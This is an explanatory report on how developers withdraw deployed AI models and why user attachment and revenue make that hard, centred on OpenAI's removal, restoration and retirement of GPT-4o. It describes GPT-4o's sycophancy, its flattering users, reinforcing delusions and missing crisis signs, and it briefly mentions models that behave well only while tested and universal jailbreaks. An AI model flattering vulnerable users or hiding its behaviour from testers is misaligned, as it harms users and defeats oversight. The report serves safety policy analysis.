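# User attachment and commercial pressure as obstacles to withdrawing AI models

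## What does withdrawing an AI model involve, and who relies on it?

Withdrawing an AI model means ending or suspending access to it after release, for some or all users. Companies do this routinely, mostly to make room for newer models. They may also have to withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful, and many plans for managing the risks of AI depend on that option because testing before release will miss some dangers. Switching off a model that runs on the developer's own computers is technically simple, but it is less certain that the developer will choose to do so once people have grown attached to the model, revenue depends on it and other businesses have built products on top of it.

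### What a developer can switch off

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Most users never have a copy of the weights. They type into an app, which sends the text to a data centre controlled by the developer or a partner company and receives a reply. A model used this way is called a hosted model. Other companies' software can also use it through an application programming interface (API). The software sends a request, receives the model's output and shows it to customers, who may not know whose model produced it.

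Businesses that build on a model want it to behave the same way from week to week, so developers sell fixed versions of it, called snapshots. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, a snapshot lets a customer lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises that snapshots with the same date are identical on every platform and do not change. Snapshots make withdrawal more precise, because a developer can remove one version and keep the others running, but they also let customers depend on one particular version. A developer that has promised not to change a snapshot can fix the model only by releasing a new version and moving customers to it.

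Sometimes more than one company decides when a model is withdrawn. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud offerings set their own retirement dates for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, so a model can be retired on one platform but still available on another.

A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once its weights are public. If it hosts the model itself, it can monitor use, limit or revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. When OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers might retrain them to remove their refusals, and that the company would have no means of adding protections or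 revoking access. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a leak has the same effect as a release. Websites that distribute open models can stop offering a file, but they cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

Withdrawal therefore offers protection only with hosted models, and how much it offers depends partly on what other models are available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones. If a developer withdraws a model because of something it can do, an open model may be able to do the same some months later.

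### Kinds of withdrawal

A developer worried about a hosted model has more options than leaving it running or shutting it down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted these options into five kinds in *Deployment corrections*, an early catalogue written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

| Kind of restriction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User-based | Block certain users; admit only those on an approved list |
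| Access frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model |
| Capability or feature | Filter outputs; shorten the text the model can take in; stop customers from retraining it |
| Use case | Prohibit high-stakes applications; cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market; cut the power; delete it; bar its return until an independent review approves |

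Any measure short of shutdown is a partial restriction, which keeps the model running with less reach. A shutdown can be permanent, or it can be a suspension that the developer intends to lift once it has fixed the problem. In a rollback, the developer replaces the model with an earlier version, which O'Brien and colleagues suggest as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service. Retirement is a planned, permanent withdrawal, usually because a newer model is taking over. Any of these can apply to only some users. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after removing and restoring it once before, but left it in the API, where its shutdown is scheduled for January 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

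The reason for a withdrawal matters as much as its form. In a safety withdrawal, someone has judged the model too harmful or risky to keep available. Ordinary retirements have more routine causes. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and gives at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Because retirements happen every few months and are well documented, while safety withdrawals are rare, people may rely too readily on evidence from retirements to answer questions about safety withdrawals.

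In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to an official announcement. For models that have been shut down, an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. Human reviewers classed 40% of these late changes as repairs to something in production and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Among changes that named a replacement, only 8% went to a different provider.

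Read quickly, the 8% suggests that withdrawing a model costs a developer very few customers. But the retiring company had typically named a successor of its own, and most of the customers had weeks or months of warning. A safety withdrawal may come overnight and take away the company's best model, and then the nearest substitute could well be a competitor's. The figure says little about that situation. A different finding of Kim's transfers better. In 94% of the migrations the developers had to edit the program's source code, because they had written the model's name directly into it, and most applications failed to move in time even with two months' warning. An unannounced withdrawal would break applications like these at once. (Public code on GitHub is not a sample of large corporate customers, who may prepare better or have far more to rebuild.)

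A company that retires old models on schedule has not shown that it would withdraw its most profitable one. Users who protest against a retirement might accept a withdrawal if the company told them the model was dangerous.

### Why safety cases count on withdrawal

People who have to argue that a model is safe to release have the most reason to care whether withdrawal works. Their argument often takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines, in words from older safety engineering, as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The nuclear industry had such documents in the 1960s. A safety case lists the ways the system could cause serious harm and gives evidence that each is unlikely or under control.

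Engineers can come close to completing that list for a reactor, but not for a general-purpose AI model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that such a model's opaque workings and open-ended uses make it hard to predict whether and how it will cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues give three more specific reasons. Some dangers arise only when a model meets other systems or inventive criminals. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Researchers also keep finding ways to make models more capable after release, for instance by connecting them to tools, so a model that passed its tests may later be able to do more than it could when tested.

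Withdrawal appeals to people who write safety cases because it does not require them to have foreseen the harm. Cutting off access stops whatever the model was doing, including things nobody had thought to test for, while a filter for dangerous biology stops only dangerous biology. If the promise to withdraw is believable, it covers the risks that the rest of the safety case does not address.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose AI model could help amateurs cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team to defeat the model's safeguards, and a mathematical model estimates risk from how long that takes. The safeguards may still collapse after release, for example if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any forbidden question. In a simulation of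 such a collapse, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable threshold. The safety case relies on the developer's promise to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, in an extreme case by restricting access, which would be before the risk became unacceptable.

The safety case depends heavily on that month. Clymer and colleagues call the figure arbitrary, and they leave harms that unfold within days as an open question. Their evidence that the developer will act in time is the developer's own written policy. They require red team members to have good credentials, earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and hold no equity in the company that might distort their incentives, but they set no corresponding requirement for the executives who would decide whether to restrict a product that brings in money. They were mainly demonstrating a way to evaluate safeguards, and they do recommend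 that developers rehearse their response before release. Still, a safety case of this type attributes part of the total risk reduction to a decision that nobody has tested.

### Four steps

Withdrawing a model protects people only if the developer detects the problem, decides to withdraw the model, carries out the withdrawal, and keeps the model withdrawn until the problem is fixed.

O'Brien and colleagues mention two ways detection can fail. Slow social effects may be severe without setting off an alarm, and analysts facing a flood of data may miss the warning that matters.

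Ordinary retirements do provide good evidence about the step of carrying out a withdrawal. From its retirement date, requests to a retired Claude model return an error. Emergency withdrawals are less well rehearsed. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks for documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version and shutting down a whole platform in a catastrophe, and finds four vendors that partly offer them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists tested playbooks for revoking API access or rolling back a model among the things the field has yet to build. These are engineering gaps that money and practice could close.

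Deciding to withdraw a model is a different kind of problem, because the people who decide usually work for the company that will bear the cost. Keeping it withdrawn is another, because switching a model off does not destroy it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make them available again. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Both policies have decent reasons behind them, including research. But they mean that a model stays withdrawn only as long as the company keeps choosing that, even when customers press for its return. Restoring the model without fixing the problem reverses the withdrawal and removes all the protection it provided.

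### What *Deployment corrections* saw in 2023

O'Brien and colleagues borrow from cybersecurity, where companies plan for emergencies in advance, and advise AI developers to set thresholds for action beforehand. For example, if there is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting, restricts the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else back to the previous generation. The plan should also name who can make these decisions. If harm would happen too quickly for people to meet, software should act automatically. In other cases, a company might give many employees the authority to act, as Toyota did with a cord that let any worker stop the production line. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, the head of a security team shuts a model down at five in the morning, while the chief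 executive is asleep, because the plan permits it.

The authors want "an extremely high bar" for the model's return, with testing that ideally involves outsiders. They also want service contracts to make exceptions for emergencies, so that a company does not restore a dangerous model to meet an uptime guarantee. They leave others to decide how to divide the authority to withdraw a model, which is perhaps the hardest question.

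O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons why a company might ignore its own plan for withdrawing a model. Withdrawal breaks customers' applications and damages the company's reputation. The company loses income during the outage, and some customers will leave for good. It may also face legal claims if its contracts do not clearly reserve the right to withdraw the model, while less cautious competitors keep selling. They expected these disincentives to do harm well before any crisis, by leading companies to build poor tools for withdrawal or to set too high a threshold for using them.

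The researchers had few past withdrawals to draw on. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. The researchers did not find these cases reassuring, because nobody had had time to build anything on either model. They expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers came to depend on them.

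Work since 2025 has identified a disincentive missing from their list, which is users' emotional attachment to a model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of reactions when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, found that a high proportion of Japanese posts expressed attachment. It argues that such bonds make a model harder to discontinue, so providers may keep old models running to avoid a backlash, even when those models have known safety weaknesses. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 27% of them. Posts from a protest overstate how common such feelings are among users in general, but they do show that the people who object loudest may have lost something that a refund or service credit will not replace. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026)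 adds that habits formed around one model may not carry over to another that performs the same functions. That weakens one of the main remedies in *Deployment corrections*, offering customers a substitute.

Companies have followed the advice on thresholds unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's framework that allows for full removal from the market "as a last resort" but does not specify precisely what would trigger it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare policies of this type with the four phases of China's emergency planning: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. They found that the core of these policies corresponds to prevention and monitoring. Withdrawing a model that is already in use, and keeping it withdrawn, would fall under response and recovery.

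## What happened when OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o?

OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it gave way after about a day and restored the model for paying customers. In February 2026 it removed the model again and did not bring it back. Between the two removals, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that GPT-4o was harming some of its users. The case bears on two of the steps in withdrawal, deciding to withdraw a model and keeping it withdrawn. It is less certain that OpenAI removed the model for safety reasons, at least the first time.

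### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Part of its appeal came from its training. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima reprinted, researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on which ones they preferred. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this kind of training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and endorse what they say whether or not it is true or good for them.

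In April 2025, OpenAI had several candidate updates to choose from. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. They report that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests, which give a new version to a sample of users and compare the results. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and OpenAI released it despite the objection.

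OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), largely agrees. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because trial users liked the update. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

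The rollback was quick, but it went back only one version. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in late March and known as GG, was among those Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI accepted its milder sycophancy because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

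Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block future launches if a model behaved badly, even if its A/B tests looked good. The promise covered models that had not yet been released, so it did not apply to GPT-4o.

### Removal and return in August 2025

By the summer OpenAI had further reasons for concern. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in March Altman received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had, and that he asked colleagues to look into it. A study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this correlation cannot show that the chatbot was the cause. On 4 August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged what it called rare instances in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional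 dependency.

Three days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) reproduced the release notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. According to the notes, there was no notice period. The old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. The old models remained available through the API.

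OpenAI's public reason for removing GPT-4o was convenience. A spokesperson told Sherwood News that the company wanted to spare users a confusing choice between models (*OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*). Altman had called the old menu a "very confusing mess" before the launch, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, and neither explanation mentioned safety.

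Users protested at once. Some had lost a working routine and others something closer to a companion. Just over 24 hours after the launch, during a public question session on Reddit, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. He wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users could select the model again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users never got it back. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* pointed out that recovering a lost companion now required a $20-a-month subscription.

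OpenAI's executives gave different accounts of how well they had foreseen users' attachment to GPT-4o. In an interview that TechBriefly (2025) summarised, Turley said he was surprised by the "level of attachment" and called it a "miss" not to have kept the model available, "at least in the interim". Altman wrote, in a post that Kellogg (2025) preserved in *Bluesky Thread*, that the company had been following such attachments closely for about a year. Both statements can be true if what the company had learned did not reach the people planning the launch. In the same post, written the week he brought GPT-4o back, Altman called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people's work depended on. He also wrote, in a passage that Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes, that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce the delusions of a user in a fragile state, which is the kind of harm for which critics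 blamed GPT-4o.

### Keeping the model and steering people away from it

OpenAI next placed a partial restriction on GPT-4o. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In late September, after GPT-4o users complained, Turley confirmed that tests had begun. He explained, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The stated purpose was to handle emotional topics with more care, but those topics were the reason many of GPT-4o's admirers had kept it.

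The topic dominated a livestream by OpenAI (2025) in which Altman answered questions that viewers had voted for. He said that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" but would not promise to keep it forever. He also said that the model had real problems, because people in a fragile psychiatric state could get worse while using it and OpenAI did not consider it healthy for minors. He thought most adults could use it without trouble. The routing was meant to let people keep GPT-4o but move them to another model when its behaviour was "really harmful", until the company had better age checks. He conceded that OpenAI had introduced the routing badly.

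The livestream took place on 28 October, according to OpenAI's listing. The day before, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) had reported the results of work with more than 170 mental health experts. Experts reviewed over 1,800 answers, and GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic ones than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. So when Altman assured customers that GPT-4o would stay, OpenAI already had a safer model in service and had measured how much safer it was. Earlier in the livestream, he had said that OpenAI would try to roll back problematic models and asked to be judged on the company's actions.

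OpenAI's employees were divided. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, Turley warned staff of severe competitive pressure and told them that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. On 6 November an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but stood by the argument, according to VentureBeat. He saw the campaign to save the model as a symptom of the problem, since people were defending the model because it was so good at pleasing them. That may be true of some campaigners, but it is a dangerous argument for a developer to rely on, because it makes every objection from users another reason to ignore them.

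Later that month, OpenAI gave API customers about three months' notice that one version of GPT-4o, chatgpt-4o-latest, would end in February. A spokesperson said OpenAI still had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

### The second removal

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in an unsigned notice that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now reflected their feedback and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI gave concentrating on the models most people used as a reason for the retirement, and did not mention harm.

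People briefed on the decision gave the Wall Street Journal a fuller explanation. According to the article in To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping the model partly because they had found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The sources are unnamed, and they said "partly", so the commercial reasons may also have mattered. Their account fits what Altman had said in October and suggests that routing had not contained the problem well enough to justify keeping the model.

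If the report is right, OpenAI carried out something close to a safety withdrawal and presented it as a routine retirement. Other developers may have done the same, so nobody can count safety withdrawals reliably from public announcements. Users also never heard the reason that might have persuaded some of them to accept the retirement.

OpenAI said that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but did not say how many people that was. The figure of 800,000 that circulated in the press applies this daily share to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of each day's users, fewer than 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on a given day, though the number who used it at least once a week was presumably higher than the daily number. The Journal said only that the share could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

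OpenAI's decisions had also pushed the figure down. By January, only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. The share among people who could choose it must have been higher than 0.1%. Even a small percentage can matter at ChatGPT's scale. In October, the company had estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it treated that as a reason for extensive safety work.

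According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o for seven weeks after others lost it on 13 February, but only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that an organisation sets up for a particular task. OpenAI withdrew it from the API one version at a time.

| Where people used GPT-4o | When access ended |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free accounts | From 7 August 2025 |
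| ChatGPT, paying individuals | From 7 August 2025; restored within days; ended again 13 February 2026 |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, snapshot of May 2024 | Scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| API, snapshots of August and November 2024 | Scheduled for 14 January 2027 |

The withdrawal was less gradual than the API dates suggest. Outside developers had received the March 2025 improvements through chatgpt-4o-latest, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that OpenAI never issued a fixed snapshot of that later model. The snapshots that were still available after the spring of 2026 all date from 2024, so they predate both the updates that caused the sycophancy scandal and the GPT-4o that most of the protesters had been talking to in the summer of 2025.

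### Did OpenAI restore a model it thought harmful?

The restoration of GPT-4o in August 2025 worries people who rely on withdrawal. Critics can say that OpenAI withdrew a model it had reason to think harmful, then brought it back unrepaired because customers complained. The dates support them, since Altman announced the return four days after the company had admitted that GPT-4o could miss signs of delusion. This account also explains why OpenAI routed GPT-4o users elsewhere in emotional conversations over the following months, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the model harmless.

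The removal is easier to explain as a clumsy product change than as a response to fears about GPT-4o's effects. OpenAI never claimed to be protecting anyone. A company acting on such fears would probably not have removed seven other models the same day, several of them known mainly for reasoning or coding, or kept GPT-4o in the API. Taken at its word, OpenAI misjudged its customers and then corrected the mistake. That explains why so many models went at once, why nobody had planned a notice period, and why the company gave in so easily, since it thought it was giving up only a shorter menu of models. On that account, bringing GPT-4o back in August was not strictly a reversal, because OpenAI had not withdrawn it as a danger to users.

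The second account better explains why OpenAI removed GPT-4o, but it does not settle whether the company should have brought the model back. By 8 August, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o for ChatGPT's users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating and readier to push back against delusional thinking. Whatever the motive for the switch, undoing it returned some users to the riskier model, and OpenAI knew of the risk. Altman announced the return in posts about usage, notice and menus. The posts included no new safeguard, and the routing plan appeared more than three weeks later.

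There is a reasonable safety argument for restoring GPT-4o. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison relayed at the time, pointed out that a model should be more careful with people who rely on it for life advice, but that losing it without warning could hurt those same people. A cautious developer might therefore have restored GPT-4o for a limited period, with protections, while helping users to move. Turley's phrase "at least in the interim" suggests this approach. But Altman announced that the model would stay for as long as usage justified it, which made its withdrawal depend on its popularity. An account of what he and his colleagues discussed between the launch and the announcement on Reddit could change this judgement. The Journal's report of internal meetings concerns the decision to retire the model in 2026.

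OpenAI's assurance in October that GPT-4o would stay is harder to defend than its response in August. The company could no longer claim to have been surprised, Altman had said that the model harmed some users, and OpenAI had figures showing that its successor did better. It still kept GPT-4o on sale for another three and a half months. In its favour, OpenAI had narrowed the model's use, and many people apply Altman's view that adults should be free to choose to products riskier than a chatbot. But the assurance, given to an audience that was demanding it, gives little reason to think that the company would withdraw a popular model on safety grounds alone.

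### Why the second removal held

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, it was the default model for everyone, and ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The February removal affected a much smaller group, who had paid for the model and deliberately selected it. OpenAI had also spent months trying to make the newer models appeal to these users. ChatGPT now had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and on 22 January, a week before announcing the removal, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational. Devoted GPT-4o users still found the newer models distant.

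Giving users notice helped somewhat. They could no longer complain that OpenAI had acted without warning, and staff used the time before the announcement to work out how to break the news respectfully. But fifteen days barely counts as "plenty of notice". After the first removal, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued that users deserved several months, except where a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm. More than 20,000 people still signed petitions in protest, and OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

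Lawsuits had made it riskier for OpenAI to keep the model. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued in August 2025, and by February 2026 a California judge had ordered that 13 cases involving ChatGPT users be consolidated. The plaintiffs' lawyers credit the lawsuits with forcing OpenAI to withdraw the model. They have an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with their claim.

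These factors all changed together, so this case doesn't show how much each one contributed. Declining use is the factor most likely to have been decisive, because Altman had named usage as the test when he restored the model, and OpenAI cited it when it removed the model for good. If so, the second withdrawal succeeded largely because OpenAI had less to lose by then. A developer facing evidence of harm from its current flagship would be in the same position as OpenAI in spring 2025, when it rolled back one bad update and left the model in place.

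Some users have still not accepted the loss of GPT-4o. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a 7 October proposal by a campaigner who calls himself BlueBeba. He asks OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, so the company would not have to keep running the model. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could never withdraw GPT-4o, whereas it could still withdraw a model restored to ChatGPT. Altman had said in the October livestream that the company might some day release old models such as the original GPT-4 as "museum artifacts", but he did not offer to do this for GPT-4o.

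The harm in this case built up slowly over long conversations and affected a minority of users. It came to light through emails, newspaper investigations and lawsuits, and OpenAI took six months to move from restoring the model to retiring it. If a model were helping someone make a weapon, the developer would not have time to adjust a successor's personality or wait for customers to leave gradually. It could also tell users that the model was dangerous, a reason OpenAI did not give in public for removing GPT-4o. The closest OpenAI came to an emergency was the April rollback, which it finished about four days after the full release of HH, while its most vocal users were demanding that the update be removed.

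## How does users' attachment put pressure on a developer?

People who use one model for months can come to depend on it for company or work. If the developer removes it, they may feel a loss that a newer model does not make up for, and some protest publicly because only the developer can restore the model. Researchers have documented this among users of Replika, an AI companion app, and later in the #keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o. It is much less certain how many ordinary users would react this way.

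### From habit to protest

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment, whereas most studies of attachment to chatbots start with people who are already devoted to one. A census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults talked to a version of an open model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. At first people found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended, the main measure of attachment, instead rose over the month. It rose faster with the warm versions, and mostly in the final week, when participants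 were about to lose daily access.

People can therefore mind losing a model more even if they enjoy it less. The warm versions raised sadness by only about 6 points on average, but these participants had not chosen their model and had used it for just a month.

People who seek out an AI companion report stronger feelings. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. When users rated how much they would mourn each loss on a 100-point scale, the average was 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. The researchers recruited participants through Replika's official forums, with help from its chief executive, so these users were probably more devoted than most.

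A replacement may not help, because people can value one model's manner and their history with it. In Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a GPT-4o user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Other users think they can move a companion to another service. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied Reddit posts about lost companions and found people taking chat logs and character descriptions with them. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that, shortly before GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT, some users were trying to build their own copies, using the API and the original model's output for training.

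In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining in the hope of getting it changed, which he called voice. Loyalty affects which they choose. Exit achieved little for someone attached to GPT-4o, because no competitor could supply the model, while OpenAI could restore it by changing a menu. Lai uses Hirschman's distinction to explain why the protesters wrote little about moving elsewhere and a great deal about rights, cruelty and betrayal. However, a hashtag that demands a model's return mostly attracts people who have already chosen voice, so researchers cannot use it to tell how many others quietly left or did not mind.

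### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Of the 1,482 posts, about 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories. The 13% figure probably overstates how many people needed GPT-4o for their work, because most of those posts were in a category for feeling validated and understood. Only 55 posts, or 3.7% of the total, were in the productivity category.

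Lai also searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", it appeared in 52%. Language about grief and friendship was not clearly linked to loss of choice. Lai interprets this to mean that taking away the choice turned private grievances into a collective demand. The figures fit that interpretation, but they are correlations between words in the same posts. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on them may simply be more inclined to write about rights. If Lai is right, developers can soften protest by giving notice and options, though an emergency withdrawal leaves little room for either.

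The reaction also varied in intensity by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Hiroki Naito compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025. He found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, where jokes, insults and criticism of the company were more common. He attributes the difference to culture, specifically to how far people define themselves through their relationships. He did not measure this, and his search terms and the habits of each language's users on X could account for some of the gap. His English figure is also well above Lai's 27% for the same month, so the percentages depend heavily on how a researcher picks posts and defines attachment.

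The largest study, Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a longer period. It draws on 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, and 48% made a demand. A post could be counted in more than one category.

| | Content of the post | Share |
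|---|---|---|
| Reasons (of posts that gave one) | Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| | Style and quality of the model's answers | 31% |
| | Users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| | No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| | Public interest or social ethics | 25% |
| | Personalised support and a history of working together | 11% |
| Demands (of posts that made one) | Explanation and accountability from the company | 46% |
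| | Restored or continued access | 42% |
| | An end to interference with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| | More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| | An end to the stigma attached to GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| | Recognition of the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |
| | Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| | Long-term preservation or release of the weights | 4% |
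| | Compensation or other redress | 1% |

An AI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts. Wu has so far checked only the labels for reasons, not those for demands, so the ranking of the demands is provisional. In that check, on a sample of 200 posts, one human researcher's labels agreed moderately to well with those of five AI models.

Demands for an explanation were more common in the posts than demands for the model's return, which suggests that a developer could answer part of the protest without restoring the model. But the 21% who objected to interference complained about measures such as safety mechanisms and the routing of emotional conversations to other models, so attachment can produce resistance to partial restrictions as well as to withdrawal. Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives.

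OpenAI gave in to protest in August 2025 but not in February 2026, when posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. The amount of protest therefore cannot by itself explain what the company did.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said the newer models were colder. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times per model and had an automated judge score all 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.7 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.8 for both later models.

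The models did differ in safety. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.2 to GPT-4o's 8.4, but somewhat more likely to give advice that it should have left to professionals. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. The researchers considered this the most critical result for safety.

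The study does not show that the protesters imagined the difference. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and the users who complained in 2026 were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2. If Keeman and Keeman tested one of the API's fixed snapshots of GPT-4o, that snapshot also predated the version most protesters had known. The study's scripted exchanges left out the shared history that users said they valued. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and no human experts checked its scores. All three models scored close to 9, so its scoring may also have been too generous to pick up differences in warmth.

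A developer can release a successor that matches the old model on a measure of empathy and still not satisfy the people who miss the old one. Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember GPT-4o's best moments, because its performance varied more, but they did not test this on users.

### How far the protesters represent ordinary users

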